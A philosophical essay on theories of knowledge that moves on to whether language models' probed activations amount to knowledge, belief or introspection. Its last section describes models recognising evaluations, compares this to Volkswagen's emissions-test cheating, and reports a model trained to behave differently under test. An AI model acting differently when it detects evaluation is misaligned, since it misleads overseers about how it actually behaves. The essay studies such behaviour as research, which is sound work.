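To apply the sensitivity condition, we ask what the sailor would have believed if no storm had been coming. The natural answer is that there would have been no depression, so the glass would not have fallen and she would have expected fair weather. But this conditional runs from a later event to an earlier one, which makes it what philosophers call a *backtracking* counterfactual. Pruss (2003) explains in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time* that Lewis held these to be usually false when the earlier event did not happen.

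Lewis gave his reasons in 1979 by ranking what makes one possible world near to another. The first priority is to avoid large, widespread violations of the actual laws of nature. The second is to match the actual world exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and the third is to avoid small, local violations. A world without tomorrow's storm could also lack the depression, but it would then differ from the actual world from several days back. The match lasts longer if history stays the same until after the barometer has fallen and a small violation of law then prevents the storm. In that world the sailor has seen the barometer fall and expects a storm, so her belief fails the sensitivity condition. The same reasoning threatens nearly every belief about the future.

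Lewis needed this result because he defined causation in terms of counterfactuals. If backtracking were allowed, we could argue that without the barometer's fall, the pressure would not have dropped and there would have been no storm. The barometer's fall would then count as a cause of the storm.

Barrington uses lightning to show that Nozick cannot accept the same rule. Someone who sees a flash nearby and believes that he is about to hear thunder surely knows it. But without backtracking, the nearest world with no thunder is one in which the lightning flashes silently. He expects thunder there too, so Nozick has to allow backtracking to count his belief as knowledge. Barrington's story about Frank and the tomato juice is meant to show that even backtracking won't always solve the problem.

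A tracking theorist can reply that people often do reason backwards in this way. In an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a man stands at a high window. We may say that if he had jumped, he would have been killed. But he is a careful man, so we may also say that if he had jumped, there would have been a net below. Lewis admitted that people use conditionals in the second way but treated the first as standard. Questions about evidence seem to call for the second. A captain who asks whether the barometer would have fallen if no storm had been coming wants to know how reliable it is, and telling him about a miracle overnight would not help. Nozick could say this because, as Adams and colleagues point out, he asked readers to use their intuitive understanding of conditionals and never committed himself to Lewis's account.

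Lewis wanted his ranking to make later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse, but Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that it often fails to do so. In his example, somebody cracks an egg into a hot pan. The laws of physics also allow a world in which she never cracked it, and one small breach of those laws would make everything afterwards in that world exactly as it is here, including the fried egg. Lewis therefore has no good reason to call that world remote. *Counterfactuals and the fixity of the past* (2014) adds that Lewis's theory requires too many exceptions to the rule that the past does not depend on the present. Both criticisms weaken the case for forbidding backtracking counterfactuals, though neither shows that such counterfactuals are true.

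Roush's version avoids the problem, because conditional probabilities have no direction in time. Given that no storm comes, the probability that the sailor doesn't expect one is 724/780, or about 0.93. Given that a storm does come, the probability that she expects it is 164/220, or about 0.75. If knowledge requires probabilities of at least 0.95, she doesn't know that a storm is coming, but only because the glass is a rough guide, not because the storm comes later.

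### Ice cubes and rubbish

Even if backtracking is allowed, some beliefs about things out of sight seem to be knowledge but are not sensitive. In a case Jonathan Vogel published in 1987, a woman leaves a glass of ice cubes in the sun on a very hot day and goes indoors. Hours later she thinks of them and believes that they have melted. Surely she knows this, but she would have believed it even if they had not melted. A defender of sensitivity can reason backwards that if the ice had not melted, the day would have been cold and she would have noticed. But perhaps a neighbour would have put the glass in a freezer without her noticing.

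Another of Vogel's cases leaves less room for this reply. A young policeman tries to disarm a mugger by shooting down the barrel of the mugger's gun. His partner cannot see the result but believes, correctly, that he missed. If his hand had been slightly to one side, he would have succeeded, and his partner would still have believed that he missed. This belief is more like a belief that a lottery ticket will lose, though, and some readers will be less sure that the partner knows. As Becker and Black report, Vogel's later diagnosis is that the sensitivity condition sometimes depends on worlds too different from ours to be relevant. This explains the ice case better than the gun case, since a world in which the policeman's hand was slightly to one side is not very different from ours.

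Sosa's bag of rubbish raises the same difficulty about the future. He drops it down the chute in his apartment building and believes that it will soon be in the basement. If it were not going to arrive, that would be because it was going to snag on the way down, and he would still believe, as he let go, that it would arrive. Using Roush's probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose one bag in 10,000 snags. Given that this bag does not arrive, the probability that Sosa doesn't believe it will arrive is 0, and it would still be 0 if only one bag in a billion snagged. If we said that he knows only that the bag will *very probably* arrive, we would have to say the same of the ice and of much else that people ordinarily claim to know.

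Safety allows Sosa to know, because the bag arrives in nearby worlds. Becker and Black mention the objection that safety theorists treat the chute and the lottery differently only by changing their standard. If a belief has to be true in *all* nearby worlds, a rare snag threatens Sosa's knowledge, but if *most* are enough, the woman with the ticket knows that she will lose. Pritchard's reply is based on how luck undermines knowledge. For the ticket to win, only a few balls need to fall differently, however long the odds, whereas for a bag to snag in a smooth chute, there would have to be something like a loose nail. That is a fair reply for a smooth chute, but if there is a nail and the bag missed it by an inch, Sosa's belief is not safe, and it is less clear that he knows.

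Goldman's theory handles the cases of the ice and the bag more easily. Sosa's letting go of the bag caused both his belief and the bag's arrival, just as leaving the glass in the sun led to both the melting and the woman's belief. These cases are also the best evidence for Russell so far. The bag's arrival doesn't cause Sosa's belief, and he would have believed the same thing if the bag had snagged. So if he knows, he knows without responding to the fact in either sense.

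### One piece of copper

Nobody perceives a law of nature. People see particular pieces of copper expand when heated and conclude that all copper does. A general fact doesn't seem able to cause a belief, and Goldman brought such facts into his causal theory only by counting logical links as part of the causal chain. The fact that all copper expands when heated entails that a particular piece does, and that piece affects the observer's eyes. Critics objected that if "causal connection" includes logical links, it no longer explains much. Clarke-Doane (2016), in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?*, cites general truths and distant events among the reasons almost all philosophers have given up the causal theory.

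Under the sensitivity condition, we know that copper expands when heated only if we would not believe it in the nearest world where it is false. On Lewis's ranking, that world is exactly like ours except that one piece of copper once fails to expand, perhaps on a planet nobody will visit. Physicists in that world would believe the law just as firmly, so the condition implies that nobody knows it. They would notice if copper always shrank when heated, but such a world is much further away.

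A better reply draws on Dretske's 1977 argument that a law is a relation between properties, not a summary of everything that happens. If no such relation held between heating copper and its expanding, nothing would make copper expand when heated, and the experiments would presumably have gone differently. Such a relation seems closer to what physicists would be wrong about if they were wrong about the law. However, Lewis's ranking of possible worlds gives so much weight to exact match with the actual world that a world in which copper expanded every time by coincidence might still rank as closer.

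The safety condition seems to make laws very easy to know. If all nearby worlds share our laws, then a man who believes the law about copper because an astrologer told him has a safe belief. But on Lewis's ranking of worlds, the condition makes laws too hard to know. Suppose the laws are deterministic and you did not raise your hand a moment ago. According to Lewis, if you had raised it, a small breach of the actual laws would have made that possible. Worlds that break the actual laws are therefore as near as worlds in which you raise your hand, and a physicist who believes those laws have no exceptions would be wrong in all of them. A safety theorist should rank worlds differently, so that the nearby ones keep our laws and differ slightly in their remote past.

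Some philosophers think copper could not have existed without behaving as it does. If they are right, the law describing this behavior holds in every possible world, and we have the same difficulty as with arithmetic.

### Damien and René

A mathematical truth could not have been false, so every belief in one trivially meets the sensitivity condition. Nozick accepted this and relied on the adherence condition to exclude lucky guesses. In *Sensitivity, safety, and impossible worlds*, Melchior (2020) gives the example of someone who guesses that 369 + 963 = 1332. The guesser could easily have picked another number, so he fails the adherence condition.

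But a belief can be steady without being knowledge. Melchior's Damien was born into a satanic cult which teaches that any two three-digit numbers add up to 666. He is a poor mathematician, so he relies on the doctrine to add 352 and 314. The answer happens to be right, and he would give it in every nearby world, so he meets all of Nozick's conditions.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* lists as an advantage of safety that it covers necessary as well as contingent truths. Roland and Cogburn, in *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, argue that it covers necessary truths only by making knowledge of them trivial. Pritchard's repair, which also considers the other beliefs that someone might have formed by the same method, excludes Damien, who would get nearly every other sum wrong, but not René, another of Melchior's inventions. In 1950,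 René believes whatever he finds in an old document that lists, without proofs, the theorems Pierre de Fermat proved, along with Fermat's last theorem. Everything on the list is true, so the document could not have misled him. Yet René surely doesn't know the last theorem, which nobody had proved by 1950.

Dretske's theory has the opposite problem. On the standard measure, an event with probability *p* generates log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, so a fair coin that lands heads generates one bit. A mathematical truth has a probability of 1, so it generates log₂ 1 = 0 bits. His definition of a signal has the same result, because a signal can carry only information that would be less than certain without it. If knowledge were always belief caused by information, nobody would know any arithmetic. Dretske did not draw that conclusion, and Adams and colleagues note that he had already restricted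 his 1971 account to empirical truths. Under the state-based definition of knowledge, by contrast, a brick knows every theorem. Both results follow because these accounts measure knowledge by the possibilities it excludes, and a theorem excludes none.

### Benacerraf's chasm

In "Mathematical Truth" (1973), Paul Benacerraf argued that a causal account of knowledge makes mathematical knowledge hard to explain. On the account he favoured, someone who knows that a sentence is true must have some causal relation to the things it refers to. Numbers, taken at face value, have no location and don't affect anything. So either sentences about numbers do not refer to numbers, or it is a mystery how anybody knows they are true.

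Russell had argued in the other direction, from people's knowledge of abstract facts to the conclusion that a fact need not help cause someone's knowledge of it. Russell's direction seems better, since the causal theory also has trouble explaining knowledge about copper. Clarke-Doane adds that Goldman excluded mathematics from his theory at the start of the paper Benacerraf cited.

Hartry Field restated the problem in 1989 without relying on any theory of knowledge. If numbers exist, mathematicians' beliefs about them are mostly true, although the numbers have never had any effect on mathematicians. This is like a man always being right about daily life in a distant village from which he gets no news. Field argued that if it seems impossible even in principle to explain why the beliefs are mostly true, that tends to undermine the belief that numbers exist.

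Clarke-Doane replies by asking what sort of explanation Field wants. If Field wants us to show that mathematical beliefs are safe, we may be able to. A true belief can be unsafe because the fact could easily have been different or because the person could easily have believed something else. Mathematical facts could not have been different, and evolution may have made our elementary mathematical beliefs more or less inevitable. More advanced theories are then those that best organise the elementary beliefs. Clarke-Doane admits that this is speculative, since natural selection most clearly favoured beliefs about things around us, such as how many lions are behind a rock, rather than beliefs about pure numbers.

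If Field wants us to show that our mathematical beliefs are sensitive, they trivially are. Field thinks we can still sensibly ask what would have been the case if some axiom had been false. Clarke-Doane answers that this test would put much more than mathematics in doubt. If, impossibly, atoms arranged in the shape of a car had not made up a car, we would still have believed in cars. If that kind of failure undermines arithmetic, it also undermines a driver's belief that she is sitting in a car.

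Perhaps mathematical facts help to explain our beliefs without causing them. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong suggested that people who believed that 2 + 3 = 4 would not have survived, because 2 + 3 is 5. Our beliefs would then, in a sense, respond to arithmetic. However, if someone sees two lions go behind a rock, then three more, and expects only four, the danger comes from the fifth lion, which is an ordinary cause.

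According to Clarke-Doane's general principle, Modal Security, information undermines all our beliefs of some kind only if it gives us reason to doubt that they are both safe and sensitive. He tests the principle on a machine that sorts sentences into logically valid and invalid ones. Its last five verdicts are all "valid", and we believe them, but then we learn that the machine was stuck. We should obviously give up those beliefs, even though the machine could not easily have given a different verdict on those sentences, and their validity could not have been different. Clarke-Doane replies that somebody might easily have fed the machine an invalid sentence, which it would also have called valid, so learning that it was stuck gives us reason to doubt that beliefs of this kind are safe.

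This is a good reply, but a belief can be both safe and sensitive without being knowledge, as René's belief in Fermat's last theorem is. If Clarke-Doane is right, Field's challenge doesn't require us to give up our mathematical beliefs, but we still have no account of how anyone knows that they are true.

### Three calculators

Another approach changes the conditionals so that the sensitivity condition is no longer trivial. Adams and colleagues use a logic in which the first half of a conditional must be relevant to the second. On their account, a boy can know that 7 + 4 = 11 from a teacher who would not say so unless it were true, but he can't know that 7 + 5 = 12 from a grandmother who is guessing.

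Melchior prefers to use impossible worlds, as Daniel Nolan proposed in 1997. Thomas Hobbes thought he had squared the circle, which is impossible. It seems true that if he had squared it, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and it seems false that they would have cared. So some of the impossible worlds in which Hobbes succeeds must be nearer to ours than others.

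Melchior then considers three pocket calculators, each of which shows 182 when someone enters 13 × 14. The first is reliable, the second shows numbers at random, and the third shows 182 whatever anyone enters. He says that in the nearest impossible worlds where 13 × 14 is not 182, the first shows something else, the second may still show 182, and the third still does. Only a belief based on the first calculator is sensitive, which is the right result.

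It is not clear that he is entitled to it. He assumes that the first calculator would still be *reliable* in the impossible world, but that the third would still be *built* the same way. If the first is also built the same way, the same currents will presumably flow through the same circuits and it will show 182. One could reply, following a suggestion of Field's, that if the mathematical facts were different, the same laws of physics would have different consequences, so the same circuits might end up in a different state. It is hard to be confident about either claim.

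The proposal helps safety theorists only if they accept that some worlds with different arithmetic are nearer than worlds in which we are brains in vats. But Nolan suggested that every impossible world is further away than any possible one. If so, the product is the same in every nearby world, and beliefs that come from the broken calculators are still safe.

We can tell the calculators apart more easily by entering 13 × 15. The first shows 195, the second could show any number, and the third shows 182. Russell caught the boy who always answered "four" in the same way. The fact that twice two is four can't vary, but the question can, and an accurate calculator or pupil gives answers that vary with the question in the right way. Roush's account of logical knowledge is similar. As Becker and Black explain, she requires someone's beliefs in a premise and in what follows from it to respond *to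 each other*. René still passes the test of varying the question if we ask him only about theorems on his list, but he has neither a proof nor a source who had one. Goldman had left mathematics to the traditional account of knowledge as justified true belief.

### How much of Russell's denial survives

Russell's denial is too strong on either reading if it covers every fact beyond the senses. His birth was such a fact, and it both helped to cause his answer and made a difference to what he answered. Read causally, the denial does hold for facts about the future and mathematics. So if anyone knows that a storm is coming or that twice two is four, knowing a fact cannot require that the fact cause the belief.

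The counterfactual reading fails for the calendar. It also fails for the barometer, unless Lewis's rule against backtracking applies to questions about evidence, which it probably shouldn't. It holds for the bag in the chute if Sosa knows where the bag is going. For arithmetic, both the reading and its denial are uninformative until somebody can say what we would have believed if twice two had not been four.

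## Whether a readable internal state is knowledge the system has

Entering a second sum was enough to tell Melchior's calculators apart. With an artificial neural network, researchers can also read and change every number inside. People have concluded from these numbers that networks know the position in a board game, whether a sentence is true, or that somebody is testing them.

A language model is a network that takes in text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the model first turns each word into a list of numbers, then passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer revises every list according to the surrounding words, so the list for "it" comes to depend on what "it" refers to. These numbers are the model's *activations*, and there are often thousands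 for each word. After the final layer, the last word's list determines the probabilities for the next word. Activations change with the text, but the model's *weights*, the settings that determine how each layer revises the lists, normally stay the same after training. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) compares the weights to the beliefs a person keeps while asleep, and the activations to the judgments she is making at the moment.

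### What a probe finds

Suppose we want to know whether a model's activations distinguish singular subjects from plural ones. We give it many sentences, record the activations *h* at one layer, and label each sentence "singular" or "plural". We then train a *probe*, a small separate classifier that receives *h* but not the sentence. The simplest kind calculates

*P*(plural) = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

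Here *w*·*h* means multiplying each activation by its own weight and adding the results, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* but does not change the language model. We then score the probe on a separate set of sentences, as in the formal account in *Conditional probing* (2021).

If the probe does well on the new sentences, the activations must differ according to whether the subject is singular or plural. A good score establishes only this differential response. The casing of Flint's computer also differed according to where the object was. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing with theories on which a state represents whatever it carries information about, and remarks that on such theories there is no special barrier to language models representing the world. On the same theories, there is also little to prevent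 the casing from representing the object's location.

A good score may not even show that the network did anything useful. The original sentence already determines whether its subject is plural, so a powerful enough probe could succeed with almost any faithful copy of it. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a *control task*. Their real task was to name each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always be number 17. No network could have worked out these tags from ordinary text, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them.

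They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe like the one above got about 97 per cent of the parts of speech right and about 71 per cent of the random tags. A probe with an extra layer did just as well on the parts of speech, but also got about 93 per cent of the random tags. Its success on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the probe could have learned most of the answers by itself.

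Easy examples can also inflate a probe's accuracy. In 2021 Belinda Li and colleagues reported that probes could identify where things were as a story progressed. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) report in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* that later work found most of this accuracy came from trivial cases. For example, if nobody in the story moves a key, a probe can locate it without keeping track of anything.

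### The Othello board

Information can be present in a network without affecting its output. To test whether it has an effect, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes to match. For example, Millière and Buckner describe a 2022 study in which erasing information about singular and plural made a model worse at choosing verbs that agreed with their subjects.

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on 20 million randomly generated games, each written as a list of moves. The network never received a board or the rules, yet it almost always predicted legal moves.

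They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes were wrong about 20 per cent of the time. Probes with an extra layer were wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent when given activations from an untrained copy of the network. Training the network had therefore made the board position much easier to read from its activations.

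Next they altered the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They counted both illegal moves that the network predicted and legal moves that it missed as errors. The average number of errors fell from about 2.7 with the activations unaltered to about 0.1 after the intervention. The intervention worked even for positions that no real game could reach, so the network cannot simply have been repeating games from its training.

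The linear probes had failed because they looked for "black" and "white" discs. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes do very well if they look for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. The network predicts moves for the two players in turn, so a disc that is "mine" on one move is "yours" on the next, and a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its reading after every move.

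Later research complicates this result. Millière and Buckner report evidence that the network has no single compact method for working out the board. It seems to use many local rules that sometimes conflict but together usually give the right answer. The evidence for a coherent model is even weaker in other domains. Drożdż and Heilbron mention networks trained on routes through a city, which predicted the next turn almost perfectly although their implied maps were incoherent, and others trained on the paths of planets, which failed to recover Newton's mechanics. This is a serious objection to saying that such a network has a *model* of the city or the solar system, but it matters less for a claim about one Othello square. People who find their way by rules of thumb that don't add up to a map can still know which street they are in.

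Interventions also need careful interpretation. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that a change to the activations can alter the output by opening a path that is dormant when the network runs normally, so the change may not show how the network usually produces that output. The effect of a change may also be surprisingly narrow. Chalmers describes how researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it still didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

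### Being wrong about the subject of a sentence

Even when the network uses a state, we may not be able to say that the state is ever wrong. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines a model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model has taken "waltzes" for a verb. To judge whether she is right, we need to know what would count as the model's state misrepresenting the word.

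Millière and Buckner describe a way to test whether a model's error came from a mistaken internal state. Suppose a model follows a singular subject with a plural verb, and a probe classifies its activations as "plural". We shift the activations towards "singular" without changing anything else in them. If the model now produces a singular verb, we have some evidence that the error occurred because its internal state represented the subject as plural. If the probe had instead classified the activations as "singular" throughout, the error would have arisen later in the model's processing.

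The test rests on the assumption that the state ought to match the subject's number, which a probe cannot establish. That standard has to come from the state's function, which in a network comes mostly from training. Matching the subject's number is quite plausibly the state's function, since training favoured whatever helped the model predict the right verb.

It is more doubtful that a readable state is knowledge when it concerns facts about the world. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that we can learn about wildlife from tracks in the snow, though the snow knows nothing about wildlife. They argue that belief requires a state whose standard of correctness is truth. I make no mistake by imagining that I am head chef at a French restaurant, but I would if I believed it. Training on text alone adjusts a model's states until they predict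 the text, so nothing would be wrong with a false picture of the world that predicted the text better. On their view, therefore, none of these states is a belief. If people then reward the model for truthful answers, its states may acquire truth as a standard.

 

That argument doesn't quite rule out beliefs in a model trained only on text. Natural selection favoured frogs for leaving offspring, yet for Millikan the frog's state means there is food there. A state in a language model might likewise have the function of matching where Paris is, because matching it helped the model predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make a similar point about people, who track the truth in some areas although evolution selected them for fitness. It is difficult to show that a particular state helped by matching the world rather than what people usually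 write.

### A direction for truth

Many researchers have looked for a state that marks statements in general as true or false. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on the activations for simple factual claims and got high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the claims contained a negation, as in "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had detected a property that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not truth itself.

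Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in 2024. They found that activations separate true statements from false ones along two directions, one of which reverses when the statement contains a negation. In a simplified version, each statement has two numbers:

| Statement | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rome is the capital of France | −1 | −1 | −2 |
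| Rome is not the capital of France | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The first number matches the truth in all four rows. But in the first two rows the second number matches it equally well, so a probe trained only on those rows may well use the sum of the two. That sum works perfectly for those rows but is useless for the other two. On this explanation, the model had a state that went with truth across both kinds of sentence, and the probes failed to detect it because of how people had chosen the examples.

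All these probes need somebody to label the statements first, so they help least where we most want help, with questions nobody can answer. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find a truth direction without labels. They took a yes-or-no question and gave the model two versions, one ending in "yes" and one in "no". A probe then gave each version a probability of being true, *p*₊ and *p*₋. They trained it to make this quantity as small as possible:

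(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second is small when the probe gives a confident answer, which keeps it from assigning 0.5 to everything. The probe could also make both terms small by detecting which version ended in "yes", so they first removed the average difference between the two sets of activations. Over six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right about 71 per cent of the time, compared with about 67 per cent when they asked the models directly.

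If the probe gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no", the first term is 0 and the second is 0.01. Swapping the two probabilities gives the same result. The method can therefore sort statements into two groups but can't identify which group is true, and Burns and colleagues scored their probe by whichever labeling of the groups did better. Russell's man who believes exactly what another disbelieves presents the same difficulty, though they didn't make the comparison.

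Compound statements can show whether a probe has true and false reversed only if we already know that "and" means *and*. A reversed probe will label some conjunctions true while labelling one of their parts false, but if we also swap "and" with "or", its reading obeys the laws of logic again. To tell which reading is right, we have to look beyond the pattern of activations, for instance at what the model goes on to write, in a language whose words already have meanings.

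A worse problem for the method is that properties other than truth also divide statements consistently. Whether most Westerners believe a statement, for example, does so nearly as well. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues randomly added the word "banana" to some movie reviews and "shed" to the others. The method often detected which word had been added instead of whether the review was favourable.

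Interventions can also help show whether a model uses an internal state. Herrmann and Levinstein describe how Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true and altered its activations along a supposed truth direction. If the model then tends to give the wrong answer, it was probably using that direction. However, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction could differ between closely related kinds of statement, such as plain and negated sentences about cities.

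### What representation and belief require

Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information for its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. She offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third condition. It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, so we can diagnose representation without testing for error. That may be right about diagnosis, but a system whose states could not misrepresent would be in the same position as the thermostat that was never mistaken.

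Herrmann and Levinstein ask for more, because they want to identify belief. The state must be accurate on questions where we would expect the model to be right, and the model must use it. It must also be coherent, so that it represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as both true or both false. Finally, it must be uniform, so that one way of reading it works for cities as well as for numbers. If the model stored truth along a single line but reversed the direction for some subjects, the state would have to be read in two ways. They say all four requirements come in degrees.

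Uniformity is the most questionable of these. They defend it on practical grounds, since we can't make much use of a state if we have to find it afresh for every topic. But a mind that stored its beliefs about cities differently from its beliefs about numbers would still have both, and they admit that such a model would in some sense have beliefs.

Chalmers sets a weaker requirement. He says that theories of what a state represents increasingly appeal to both information and use, and that any adequate theory must allow for the possibility of error. He also suggests speaking of *generalised propositional attitudes*, which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat, to which McCarthy ascribed beliefs, can then represent that it is 60 degrees and aim for 70.

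| | Information is present | The system uses it | The state can be wrong | The system can report it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harding, for representation | yes | yes | yes | not required |
| Herrmann and Levinstein, for belief | yes, as accuracy | yes | follows from representing truth | not required |
| Chalmers, for generalised attitudes | usually | usually | yes | not required |

None of these accounts requires the system to be able to say what state it is in, which Kornblith's plover can't do. But people who think a knower must be able to give reasons will want a report, and a model at least produces sentences.

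### Answers that a model never gives

In *Inside-Out* (2025), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tried to measure how much factual knowledge models have but don't express. For each question, they collected correct and incorrect answers, paired each correct answer with each incorrect one, and measured knowledge as the proportion of pairs in which the correct answer ranked higher. Suppose there are two correct answers and three wrong ones, which makes six pairs. If the model's own output probabilities rank them wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong, the correct answer ranks higher in three pairs, and the score is 0.5. If a probe on the activations ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, the score is 1. Gekhman and colleagues call the difference between the two scores *hidden knowledge*.

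Across three models, the probe scored on average 40 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the models' own probabilities. In some cases the probe ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model had produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

This resembles a person who can't recall a name but recognises it at once, and we would normally say that she knew it. But she recognises the name herself, whereas here an outside classifier picks out the right answer, having learned from other questions how correct answers show up in the activations. The model still assigns a higher probability to the wrong answer. The activations certainly contain the information, since the classifier can't have learned the particular fact from questions about something else. But so far the state is more like the tracks in the snow. We would have better evidence that the model itself knows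 the answer if the state guided something else the model does, such as giving advice that makes sense only if the hidden answer is right.

Drożdż and Heilbron found a different kind of gap, which can be measured without a probe. Their models read short stories in which people moved objects. In one version of the test, the models had to name an object's final location. In the other, the experimenters only checked whether the model gave the correct ending a higher probability than an incorrect one. Training some models to follow instructions raised their scores on the first version by as much as 52 percentage points but did not improve their scores on the second, where one small model fell from 88.5 to 78 per cent. The training seems to have taught these models how to answer the question rather than where the objects were. Since the models' own predictions already favoured the right place,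 the case that they had kept track of the objects is stronger than the case for hidden knowledge.

### Asking a model about its own activations

Besides giving the right answer, a model might report on the state that produced it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on something inside the model that nobody could recover from the input alone, which they call *privileged access*. It must also come from a state that is *about* another of the model's states, not one that merely varies with it. They apply these conditions to experiments that seemed to show introspection.

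In one of them, Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted a model's activations into two classes, using a probe trained on whether descriptions of actions contained an ethical violation. They showed the model examples labelled with these classes, and it learned to classify new ones. This suggested that the model could report its own activations, though it could also have classified the examples by noticing which actions were wrong. Singh and colleagues therefore trained the probe on shuffled labels, much as Hewitt and Liang had used random tags. The resulting classes still depended on the activations but were unrelated to ethics, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by always choosing the more common class.

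In another experiment, a model read a text that contradicted a fact it had learned, for example by saying that the capital of France is Rome rather than Paris. The model then predicted how strongly its activations favoured each answer, choosing among three levels. Singh and colleagues gave a probe only the model's initial lists of numbers for "France" and "Rome", from before any layer had processed them. For one model, Gemma, the probe was right 57 per cent of the time about the learned answer and 50 per cent about the text's answer, compared with 48 and 42 per cent for the model itself.

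These results weaken the evidence for introspection, but they don't show that models lack it. A person who can say what she believes might also fail to learn to report an arbitrary mixture of signals from her neurons. Singh and colleagues conclude only that the evidence is insufficient.

Jack Lindsey's 2025 experiment avoided the problem with the input. He told Claude models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations, and on some trials he added a pattern corresponding to a particular concept, with nothing in the text to indicate that he had. At the most favourable setting, the best model reported an injection on about a fifth of those trials, and it almost never reported one when there had been none.

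But perhaps the models were only detecting that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues couldn't run Lindsey's models, so they used models whose activations anyone can access. They added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some subject. Two models that had reproduced Lindsey's result, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was added as a possible answer, the models couldn't reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injection.

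The second condition is harder to test. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are too large. The rule could be very reliable, and its report would depend on the machine's internal state, but it would be no more introspective than a warning light. Singh and colleagues also mention work by Felix Binder and colleagues that gives better evidence of privileged access. Binder's team trained models to predict their own behaviour, and found that a model predicted its behaviour better than a second model could predict it from the same information. They acknowledged, though, that the first model may just have run through what it would do, without representing any of its own states.

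A model that fails at introspection may still know facts about France, just as a patient with blindsight can be wrong about what guides his pointing and still know what day it is. But the model's reports about itself would lack the authority that Sellars required.

### Knowing that it is a test

From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software could detect an official emissions test. It used signals such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel, which stays nearly still when a car is on laboratory rollers. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road. Its internal state carried information about whether the car was being tested, the engine used that information, and the state could be wrong, for example if someone drove along a straight road in a way that resembled a test. The engineers had also given it the function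 of detecting tests. The software therefore meets all of Harding's criteria, but nobody thought that the cars knew about the tests in the way the engineers did.

Language models can detect tests too. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from evaluations and some from ordinary use, and asked how likely each was to be an evaluation. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored a randomly chosen evaluation higher than a randomly chosen item from ordinary use about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for people. The same year, Jord Nguyen and colleagues found that linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B could separate evaluations from real use.

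Neither result shows that models *behave* differently because they recognise a test. Different behaviour would not show recognition either, since evaluations contain more multiple-choice questions than ordinary conversations do, and a model may respond differently to that format whether or not it recognises a test.

A third experiment, from 2025, connects recognition with behaviour more closely. Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints, which are notes about what sort of data a piece of code expects, during evaluation but not in ordinary use. They then changed its activations along a direction they had found in the model before this training. The model now wrote code as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. This is good evidence that the model used a state connected with being tested. But the experiment covers only one behaviour,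 which the researchers had trained into the model, and the Volkswagen also had one behaviour that changed under test.

To show that such a state is knowledge, researchers would first have to show that it is about tests. Most evaluations look artificial, so the state might be responding to artificial prompts instead. Researchers would have to include real requests that look artificial and tests that look real, and check which of the two features the state tracks. They would also need to show that the state affects more than one habit. A woman who realises that a stranger is testing her may try harder, cheat, complain or warn the next candidate, depending on what she wants. If changing one state altered a model's behaviour in similarly varied ways, each suited to the model's goal at the time, this would be much better evidence of belief than a change in type hints alone.

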